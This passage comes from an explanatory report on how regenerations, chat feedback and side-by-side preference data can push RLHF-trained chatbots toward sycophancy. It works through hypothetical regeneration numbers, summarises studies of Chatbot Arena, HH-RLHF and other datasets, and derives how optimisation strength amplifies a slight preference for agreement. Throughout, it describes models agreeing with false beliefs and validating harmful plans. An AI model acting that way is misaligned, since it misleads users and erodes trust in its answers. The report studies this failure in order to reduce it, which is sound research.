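The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose people ask a chatbot questions that contain a false belief. Each time it answers, the model agrees with the belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Users regenerate 40% of the corrections and 10% of the agreeing answers, and keep the rest.

Out of 10,000 first answers, 3,000 agree with the user and 7,000 correct the user. Users keep 2,700 of the agreeing answers and 4,200 of the corrections, so 39% of the answers they keep agree with them, compared with 30% of the answers the model gives. The share stays at 39% if users regenerate until they are satisfied, because the chances of agreeing and of being kept are the same for every new answer.

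Suppose a developer turns regenerations into preference pairs by marking each answer that a user kept as better than the one it replaced. Users regenerate 2,800 corrections. The model agrees with the user in 840 of the replacements, and users keep 756 of those. Users also regenerate 300 agreeing answers. The model corrects the user in 210 of the replacements, and users keep 126 of those. Agreement is therefore marked as better in 756 pairs and correction in 126, a ratio of 6 to 1. The other pairs contain two answers of the same kind, so they have no bearing on agreement.

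The general formula uses $p$ for the chance that the model agrees, $a$ for the chance that the user regenerates a correction, and $b$ for the chance that the user regenerates an agreeing answer. The ratio of pairs that favour agreement to pairs that favour correction is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a \cdot p\,(1-b)}{p\,b \cdot (1-p)(1-a)} = \frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

The chance that the model agrees cancels out of the ratio, because every mixed pair needs one agreeing answer and one correction, whichever came first. If the model agreed with false beliefs only 1% of the time, the ratio would still be 6 to 1, but the 10,000 conversations would yield about 42 mixed pairs instead of 882. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is therefore protected by producing fewer of these pairs.

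The result also explains why the pairs look so much more lopsided than the kept answers. Users kept 6,900 of the first answers, and those conversations produced no pairs. The pairs come only from people who asked again, most of whom were reacting to a correction. A reward model that fitted the pairs perfectly would score agreeing answers about 1.8 points (the natural logarithm of 6) higher than corrections on the Bradley–Terry scale. The average preference in the older experiments on selective exposure corresponds to 0.65 points on the same scale.

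Regenerating for other reasons weakens this effect but does not remove it. Suppose that every answer also has a 20% chance of being regenerated for an unrelated reason, such as its length or a wish for variety. Users would then regenerate 52% of corrections ($1 - 0.6 \times 0.8$) and 28% of agreeing answers ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$). The ratio would fall to about 2.8 to 1, or to 1.9 to 1 if the chance of an unrelated regeneration were 50%. A service with millions of users would still have enough pairs to detect the remaining effect.

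The lean toward agreement reverses if the two rates are swapped, so that users regenerate 10% of corrections and 40% of agreeing answers. Users might do this if they test the advice and find that it fails.

| Users in the example | Corrections regenerated | Agreeing answers regenerated | Agreement among kept answers | Pairs favouring agreement against pairs favouring correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
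| Dislike corrections | 40% | 10% | 39% | 6 to 1 |
| Dislike corrections, and also regenerate for unrelated reasons | 52% | 28% | 39% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Check facts | 10% | 40% | 22% | 1 to 6 |

Real logs would contain both sorts of user. If a quarter of users checked facts and the rest disliked corrections, and nobody regenerated for unrelated reasons, the ratio would be 2.1 to 1. If the two groups were the same size, their effects would cancel out. But users catch mistakes in code more easily than mistakes in advice about their health or marriage. The pairs could therefore favour correction on programming questions and agreement on personal ones, even if the total looked balanced.

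The example makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that unrelated reasons for regenerating affect corrections and agreeing answers equally. A correction often needs an explanation, so it may be longer than an answer that agrees with the user. If people regenerate answers because they are long, those regenerations will count against corrections, and a reward model could learn to penalize correcting users who only wanted a shorter answer. The opposite could happen if agreeing answers were padded with praise.

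The other doubtful assumption is that users keep an answer because they accept it. In the GPT-3.5 survey, a third of the reactions to a bad answer were not visible in the conversation. If everybody who regenerated did so only once and then stopped regardless of the second answer, stopping would not show what they liked, and the ratio would be $a/b$. This ratio favours agreement less strongly, by 4 to 1 in the basic example and about 1.9 to 1 with a 20% chance of unrelated regenerations.

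### What users type in chat logs

Public chat logs show retries but not regenerations. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) hand-labelled 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from the site now called Arena. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations.

| What the user does | Cases out of 101 | What a developer can learn from it |
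|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 37 | The user wanted something else, often without saying what |
| Asks for clarification | 24 | The answer left something out, but may have been on the right track |
| Says what was wrong and how to fix it | 18 | What the user wants changed |
| Says only that the answer was wrong | 13 | The user rejected the answer |
| Thanks or praises the model | 9 | The user liked the answer |

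Retries were the most common kind of feedback in this sample and among the least informative. Thanks and praise were rare, probably because complaining, unlike thanking, can get the user a better answer.

Other researchers get very different totals. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. They found such signs in 12.8% of the conversations, with over three times as many dissatisfied messages as satisfied ones. Liu and colleagues, working by hand on 34 conversations from the same collection, found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The gap is far too large for the small sample to explain. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while the WildFeedback criteria cover signs such as a demand for revision, a complaint about style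 or a user pointing out a factual error. It's safe to say that users complain in writing more often than they praise, but there is no agreed figure for how often they do either.

The categories can also mix satisfied users with dissatisfied ones. Repeating a request with nothing new is the nearest equivalent to pressing "Try again", and Jin and colleagues give two examples of it in their WildChat study at Meta. In one, a user asks again for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, adding only the word "best", and does seem dissatisfied. In the other, a user who has received 20 ideas for summer camp themes, then 20 more creative ones, asks for 20 more. This user may be delighted, in which case a developer who treated the second list as a rejected answer would be training the model against an answer the user liked.

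Refusals seem to be a minor cause of complaints. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 model responses from each of several groups and found refusals in about 2.5% of those from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat. The rate was similar whether the user then complained, praised the response or did neither. People could still be more likely to regenerate a refusal than to argue with it, which these logs wouldn't show.

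### Whether the second answer is better

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a retry could supply a preference pair, assuming that the second answer is better than the first. Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption. They took conversations in which the user had given negative feedback, including retries, and used a reward model to score the answers before and after the feedback. When the reward model was given the feedback, the later answer scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. When it was given only the original request, the later answer scored higher 25% and 29% of the time. Even with the feedback included, a developer who always preferred the second answer would often be wrong.

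The assumption is weaker still for regenerations. A typed complaint gives the model information it can use to revise its answer, but a plain "Try again" only makes it generate another answer to the same message, and there is no general reason to expect the second to be better. Any useful information must come from what the user does next, so the invented example counted only answers that users kept.

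Retries also lack the content that makes complaints useful. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new answer to match. They then paired it with the answer the user had complained about. Training on these pairs raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 17% to 37% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers to general requests. But GPT-4 is a much stronger model, so Phi 3 may have improved mainly by imitating it. When the three small models wrote the new answers themselves, the gains were smaller, and one model got worse on all three general benchmarks.

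Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by having GPT-4o-mini write replacement answers with and without the user's feedback. Models trained on the answers that used the feedback did better than models trained on the other answers on a set of short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse on longer and harder questions in all four. Perhaps the harder requests were already clear, so a model that had learned to guess at unspoken wishes followed them less closely.

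In a reply to that work, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated complaint. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it. In real conversations, it dealt with 53% of users' complaints when it could see them and 26% when it couldn't. In the real cases where only the answer written with feedback dealt with the complaint, an AI judge preferred that answer just 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for a larger one.

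This is good evidence that a complaint helps when it is right, as every complaint in the planted-error experiment was. The results from real conversations are weaker evidence that the new answers were more accurate, because a complaint counted as resolved if the new answer did what the user had asked. Giving the user with a cold a dose of amoxicillin would therefore count. The automatic check on real conversations also agreed only weakly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

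The same study estimates how much feedback concerns one person's tastes or needs. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad answer to the original question. An AI model judged that 47.9% of the negative feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same thing, and a human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of its decisions. If regenerations are similar, around half of them reveal little about which answer is better in general, though this noise wouldn't necessarily favour either agreement or correction.

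Developers can remove some of it by recording what happened before the user asked again. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) gives an example from a commercial assistant for creative work. Users of its chat reformulated their requests more often than users of an ordinary search gallery (44.4% against 33.1%), but most of the chat requests hadn't involved a search. Users could see a design and wanted it changed, for example by making it bluer. The higher rate therefore didn't necessarily mean that the chat was worse at finding things. Counting reformulations after a search separately solved this problem.

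The same approach would remove regenerations that follow an error message, an interrupted answer or a click on "More Concise". It wouldn't separate users who reject a false answer from users who reject a true one, because both have just read a complete answer to a factual question. Separating them requires checking the replaced answers. A company that keeps those answers could sample messages containing a false belief, label each answer as agreeing with the belief or correcting it, and count how often users regenerate each kind. That would give $a$ and $b$ directly.

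## Whether users pick the more agreeable of two answers

Choices between side-by-side answers are easier to study than regenerations because several large collections of them are public. Researchers can check whether the more agreeable answer won and whether it was the better one. None of these collections was designed to record regenerations. Paid workers made most of the choices, with the main exception being Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts.

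### What predicted people's choices in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. It could also call a tie. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

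$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 for a tie, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in scores split into one part per feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

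Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen. This held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, although sounding authoritative was sometimes a better predictor. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

However, no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An otherwise equal answer that matched the user's views would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. That is a gap of 0.24 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 0.65 for the average preference in the selective exposure experiments.

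A strength of the analysis is that it compares answers rated equally truthful by GPT-4. Its weakness is that it combines users' beliefs with their preferences. If a user mentions being vegan, a vegan recipe suits them better than a beef one, and they ought to choose it. Some of the effect must come from answers that did what the user wanted.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that going outside in cold weather with wet hair gives you a cold. For each one, a model wrote a correction with an explanation and a paragraph defending the misconception. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of the defence and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared the correction with the defence for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons in total.

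The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception sounded more plausible. The researchers measured plausibility as the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, gave of the statement being true. Some statements in the hardest group, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", are at least debatable, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

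This result is hard to apply to ordinary users. The crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs in question, so they had no pride to protect, and a real believer would presumably choose the correction less often. On the other hand, they weren't allowed to look anything up, and the false answers came from a model instructed to deceive people subtly. The experiment shows that people can be fooled, not that they want agreement, though the resulting training data would look the same.

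### A grader that checks the user's claim

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers, most of them at Meta, built an automated grader out of a language model, which for the main results was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It works in three steps:

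1. It finds the claims in the user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also labels how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do.
2. It places the answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability. The steps are strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6).
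3. Fixed rules combine the labels. An answer that doesn't challenge a claim in need of correction gets a flag for inappropriate agreement. An answer that strongly challenges a valid claim gets a flag for inappropriate pushback.

In the example of the cold, the grader should label the claim about antibiotics as invalid and flag the answer that suggests a dose.

The researchers tested the grader on 299 answers that three of them had labelled by hand. It agreed with the majority on 275 (92%). In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that at least two of the three considered acceptable. It also matched the judgement of five experts on 92 of 99 further answers. The grader seems to miss very little inappropriate agreement, but about one in six of its flags in the larger test was a false alarm.

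These tests checked whether the grader can recognise inappropriate agreement in a single answer. Most of the results below depend on the harder judgement of whether one answer is more agreeable than another. The researchers had three language models grade the same pairs, and any two models gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of them. But the averages for each dataset were similar whichever model did the grading, so the overall results are more trustworthy than the grade of any particular pair.

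### How often the more agreeable answer won

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. For Community Alignment, they paired the chosen answer with each of the other three.

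The main measure is a win–loss margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties, which makes the datasets easier to compare.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
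| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In every dataset, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness, so many picks contain no information about agreement. When the answers differed, crowdworkers and Arena voters both preferred the more agreeable one by about 1.4 to 1 (0.36 points on the Bradley–Terry scale). Community Alignment's annotators had almost no preference, even in its English conversations alone, where the margin was +0.7.

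These numbers include users who were right, so the flags for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback are more relevant to sycophancy. In most pairs, either both answers were flagged or neither was. The table below covers the remaining pairs, in which only one answer was flagged, and shows how often users picked that answer. The percentages in brackets are shares of all pairs.

| Dataset | Answer with inappropriate agreement won | Answer with inappropriate pushback won |
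|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% (8.8% against 6.4%) | 41% (5.9% against 8.5%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% (10.9% against 8.8%) | 26% (2.2% against 6.3%) |
| Community Alignment | 50% (6.6% against 6.5%) | 39% (1.1% against 1.7%) |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the difference for inappropriate agreement as slight, and in Chatbot Arena it is only 2 points. But if voters there reliably preferred good guidance, answers that wrongly agree would lose most of their comparisons, and they won slightly more than half.

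Arena voters were much better at rejecting answers that made the opposite mistake of wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one answer did this, they rejected it about three times out of four. A likely reason is that people can often tell when a model wrongly corrects them but don't notice when it agrees with their mistakes. If so, their picks contain useful information about unnecessary corrections but very little about missing ones. A model trained on these picks could learn that challenging users is risky without learning when it is needed.

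Some of the answers the grader flagged for inappropriate agreement were probably fine and deserved to win, so the true figure for Chatbot Arena could be somewhat below 55%. But it would have to be far lower to show that voters reliably reject undeserved agreement.

### Which claims people wanted agreement on

The researchers also broke the margins down by the type of claim. A positive number means that people preferred the more agreeable answer.

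| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

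The first two rows are reassuring. People preferred agreement when they were right, as they should. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative.

The worrying results are from Chatbot Arena, whose largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. One of the paper's examples of a moral case is a tenant who wants to use several accounts to ruin the ratings of a landlord who ignored black mould for six months. A sycophantic answer would help the tenant do this, while a good one would sympathise and suggest one honest review.

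The number is uncertain because groups in the breakdown can have as few as about 100 pairs, for which sampling error alone would be roughly 15 points in either direction. Only 18% of the Chatbot Arena examples involved a moral or interpersonal claim, while 86% involved a factual claim. Still, the margin for contested moral claims is nearly as large, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

Users' attitudes also mattered. Some users were defensive, presented the matter as settled or made it clear that they wanted validation. When these users made valid claims in Chatbot Arena, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points, compared with 13.4 points for users who invited criticism. Users who invited criticism and made an invalid claim preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. This fits the complaints on Reddit from people who wanted the model to find fault with their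 ideas.

As the amount of harm at stake rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A plausible explanation is that the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were judging somebody else's problem, or one they had made up for the job, which made it easier to choose the sensible answer about, say, a risky investment.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, as users of a chat service do, which is a reason to give it more weight than the other two datasets. Experiments with whole chatbots also suggest that people prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot rather than a neutral or a challenging one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot lower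 on respect, satisfaction and trust. But Arena's visitors aren't typical users either. They come to compare models, and some presumably test them with claims they know to be false. Those voters would reward corrections, so the preference for agreement among ordinary users could be stronger than Arena's votes suggest.

Community Alignment is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Its American annotators favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, the category that includes the antibiotics question. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices. The preference apparently depends on the subject, because the same group favored the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities.

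### Advice with no right answer

Many requests for advice contain no checkable claim. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in such cases by asking whether an answer protects the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the image of themselves that people want to maintain. GPT-4o labelled answers for three behaviours: validation (reassuring the user about their feelings or point of view), indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear advice) and framing (accepting the user's assumptions without question).

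They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

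The differences for validation and indirectness were statistically significant but small. There was no significant difference for framing, where an answer leaves the user's assumptions unchallenged, which is the closest of the three to agreeing with a false belief. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy, which is fair for validation but not for framing.

The labels also don't record whether the behaviour was appropriate. Validation may be what a grieving person needs, and a vague answer may be the honest one if the user has left out important details. The small preference for validation therefore may or may not have been a mistake. The results do confirm, with a different grader and mostly different data, that any general preference for pleasing answers is weak.

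### What else differs between the two answers

Two answers rarely differ only in whether they agree with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the answers usually come from different models, and one model may be better. If a user makes a correct claim and the weaker model disputes it, a vote for the stronger model looks like a vote for agreement. This probably explains much of the margin on valid factual claims.

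*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to mark which answer in each Arena pair had more of a given trait, then measured how closely the marks matched people's votes. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Traits of winning answers | Score | Traits of losing answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
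| Longer | 0.16 | More evasive in tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Accuracy mattered to voters, but formatting and length were more closely related to their votes. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same answers, length was related to both groups' judgments, with a score of about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts.

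Some of these habits would count against corrections even if voters had no desire for agreement. Voters who dislike refusals might reject the answer that corrects the user with the cold because it also declines to give a dose. Voters might also prefer an agreeing answer that sounds confident to a careful correction that admits uncertainty. But their preference for length probably helps corrections in arena votes, since many corrections are longer, although the extra length might count against them in regenerations.

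*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds similar patterns in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French arena. The use of bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable relationship with winning. According to the same paper, Arena deals with the problem by including length and formatting in the model it uses for rankings. In simplified form, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots)}}$$

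where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the models, each $d$ is a difference between the answers, such as length or the number of headings, and each $\beta$ is how much voters reward that difference. Arena can then rank models by $s$ alone. A model that wins only because it writes long answers gets no credit for it.

This adjustment improves the ranking but doesn't change the votes. A developer who trains on the raw votes without a similar correction will also train on voters' taste for long, well-formatted answers. An arena could in principle add a term for agreement to the formula, but a general term would also cancel the credit that models deserve for agreeing with users who are right. The term would have to apply only to claims that needed correcting, which would require something like the Meta grader.

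Sharma and colleagues adjusted for style, and matching the user's views still predicted which answer won. The margins in the Meta study are simple counts without this adjustment, so part of the 23.4-point margin for invalid moral claims could come from voters who preferred a warmer or more confident answer and cared less about whether it agreed.

### Two ways to read the evidence

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider their results evidence against the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. On average, users prefer agreeable answers only modestly, ties are common, and many of the larger preferences for agreeable answers occur when the user was right. The ELEPHANT comparison supports this interpretation. A developer who looked only at the average could reasonably decide there was little to fix.

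Averages may be the wrong measure, because a reward model scores answers to particular prompts, and sensible choices about valid claims don't necessarily offset bad choices about invalid ones. In the dataset that best resembles a chat service, the preference for agreement was strongest on moral claims that called for correction, and it roughly doubled when the stakes were high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward.

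The second reading matters more for training, but its most striking evidence comes from small groups in a single dataset. It is safer to conclude that users do not reliably pick the correction when they need one. Premise 2 therefore holds only weakly for side-by-side picks. Chatbot Arena's votes favour inappropriate agreement by about 1.2 to 1, far less than the 6 to 1 in the invented example about regenerations. A preference this slight would show up clearly only in a large dataset.

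### Collecting better choices or rebalancing them

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers use a more representative pool of annotators and select examples for diversity, which might capture more of people's preferences against undeserved agreement. The near-zero margin in Community Alignment is encouraging, but it may not be due to how its annotators were recruited and instructed, because its prompts also contain fewer factual claims than those in the other datasets and many more claims about how people see themselves.

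A chat service can't choose its users, and asking them which answer is more accurate may not help much if they mistake agreement for a lack of bias. Hiring people with no stake in the question would avoid some of the problem, but they wouldn't know users' needs as directly as the users do.

The other proposal is to rebalance the data before training. A developer would label each pair by the validity of the claim, the user's openness and the subject, then give less weight to groups of pairs in which people favoured inappropriate agreement. For Chatbot Arena, counting each win for inappropriate agreement as about 0.8 of a normal vote would cancel the lean towards it. However, this would only make the data neutral between correcting a false belief and going along with it. To teach a model to correct users, the developer would also have to discard or reverse some of the users' choices.

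At that point the developer is relying on the grader rather than on the users, which isn't necessarily bad. Users' picks remain useful for judging tone, format and whether an answer met their needs, and a grader can handle the question users are least able to judge. But the grader's mistakes would enter the training data in place of the users'. A grader that flags too many answers would teach the model to argue with people who are right, which is the one mistake Arena voters are good at catching.

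Cheng and colleagues propose adding answers that are polite, truthful and otherwise good but not sycophantic. They also tested a form of rebalancing on Llama-8B, a small open model from Meta. They built new preference pairs, marking an affirming answer as preferred if the human adviser had affirmed the user and a non-affirming one if not. They then trained the model directly on these pairs, with a separate version for each behaviour.

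Before training, Llama-8B validated people asking for advice 59 percentage points more often than human advisers did. After training on the validation pairs, it did so 12 points less often than the humans. Indirectness fell from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below. But training on the framing pairs barely changed framing, which went from 30 to 32 points above the human rate. The version trained to be less indirect did better on framing, at 18 points above the human rate.

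In this test of only one small model, the pairs that taught it to stop soothing people worked well, but the pairs meant to teach it to question their assumptions did not. If the pattern holds in other models, a developer could rebalance the data, see much less flattery and still have a model that accepts the user's premise that antibiotics cure colds.

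## How training turns a small tilt in choices into a larger one

A slight preference for agreement in users' choices matters much more if training enlarges it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when that happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training that uses a reward model. The first half of their theory explains how people's choices shape a reward model's scores (premise 3), and the second half explains how those scores shape the trained model's behaviour (premise 4). The theory applies to preference pairs from any source, including regenerations, but their experiments used reward models trained on side-by-side comparisons.

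### From wins to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula also works backwards, from choices to scores. If people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $P$, the scores that fit their choices differ by

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 55% share of wins gives 0.20. The 6 to 1 ratio from the invented regeneration example gives $\ln 6$, or about 1.79.

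Most messages have many possible agreeing answers and many possible corrections, so Shapira and colleagues compare averages. For a message that contains a false belief, they define the reward gap as the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. They prove that if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a reward model trained on unlimited data will have a gap equal to the average of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all mixed pairs (one agreeing answer and one correction). Here $P$ is the probability that people choose the agreeing answer in a pair.

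This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% contain such dangerous advice that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average reward gap is −0.02, because a heavy loss lowers the average more than a narrow win raises it. So the 55% win rate of wrongly agreeing answers in Chatbot Arena doesn't prove by itself that a reward model trained on the votes would favour agreement.

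Real reward models also make mistakes in predicting people's choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive as long as the preference for agreement is large enough compared with the average mistake. If every chance of winning lies between 10% and 90%, a 6 to 1 preference guarantees a positive gap for an average mistake of up to 16 percentage points. For a preference of 1.2 to 1, the limit is 1.6 points. These limits are for the worst case, so the gap may well stay positive with a slight preference and larger mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed.

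They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since someone with a misconception will tend to favour answers that share it. If they are right, regenerations, retries and users' picks are riskier training data than paid workers' judgements of other people's prompts.

### The trade-off in training

A developer who trained only for high scores would soon get strange answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

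$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the trained model gives answer $y$ to message $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the same chance for the starting model. The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' chances differ and is zero if they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the optimisation, with a larger $\beta$ making it cheaper to move away from the starting model. (Many papers use β for the penalty's coefficient instead, so a small β there means strong optimisation.)

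The best possible trained model has a simple formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x, y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e$ raised to the power of β times the answer's score. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the invented example, the model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and users' regenerations favour agreement by 6 to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that every agreeing answer scores 1.79 and every correction scores 0. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the agreeing answers' share of 0.3 by 6, giving 1.8, and leaves the corrections' 0.7 unchanged. Agreement therefore rises to $1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7) = 72\%$. At $\beta = 0.5$, it rises only to 51%.

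The penalty stops the model from agreeing every time. Going from 72% to 100% agreement would raise the average score by 0.50 but increase the KL divergence from 0.37 to 1.20. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty would therefore grow by 0.83, more than the gain in score.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. If users prefer agreement by $k$ to 1, and the scores are the same within each class, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $k^\beta$. This multiplier equals $k$ when $\beta = 1$, is smaller than $k$ when $\beta$ is below 1, and is larger when $\beta$ is above 1. The table compares the invented 6 to 1 preference with one of 1.2 to 1, about the size of the preference for inappropriate agreement in Chatbot Arena.

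| Optimisation strength β | Agreement after training, 1.2 to 1 preference | Agreement after training, 6 to 1 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 51% |
| 1 | 34% | 72% |
| 5 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |

A slight preference can therefore become a marked habit, as premise 4 requires, but only under strong optimisation. A preference of 1.2 to 1 has about the same effect at $\beta = 10$ as one of 6 to 1 at $\beta = 1$.

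Experimenters do use large values of $\beta$. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty coefficient of 0.02, which is $\beta = 50$ in the notation used here. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and they stopped after 600 steps, so the slight preferences in their data need not all have become near certainties. As they point out, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the scores is known.

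Without any penalty, a model trained only to maximise the score would always give the more popular answer, however small the majority. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse". They give the example of 51% of people preferring one answer and 49% the other. The model would always give the first answer, even if the reward model had captured the split perfectly.

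Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it. In tests on two models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch by about 29% and 41%. Matching people's preferences is sensible for matters of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee. But if users preferred, by 6 to 1, to see a false belief confirmed, a perfectly matched model would agree with it 86% of the time.

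### When agreement rises

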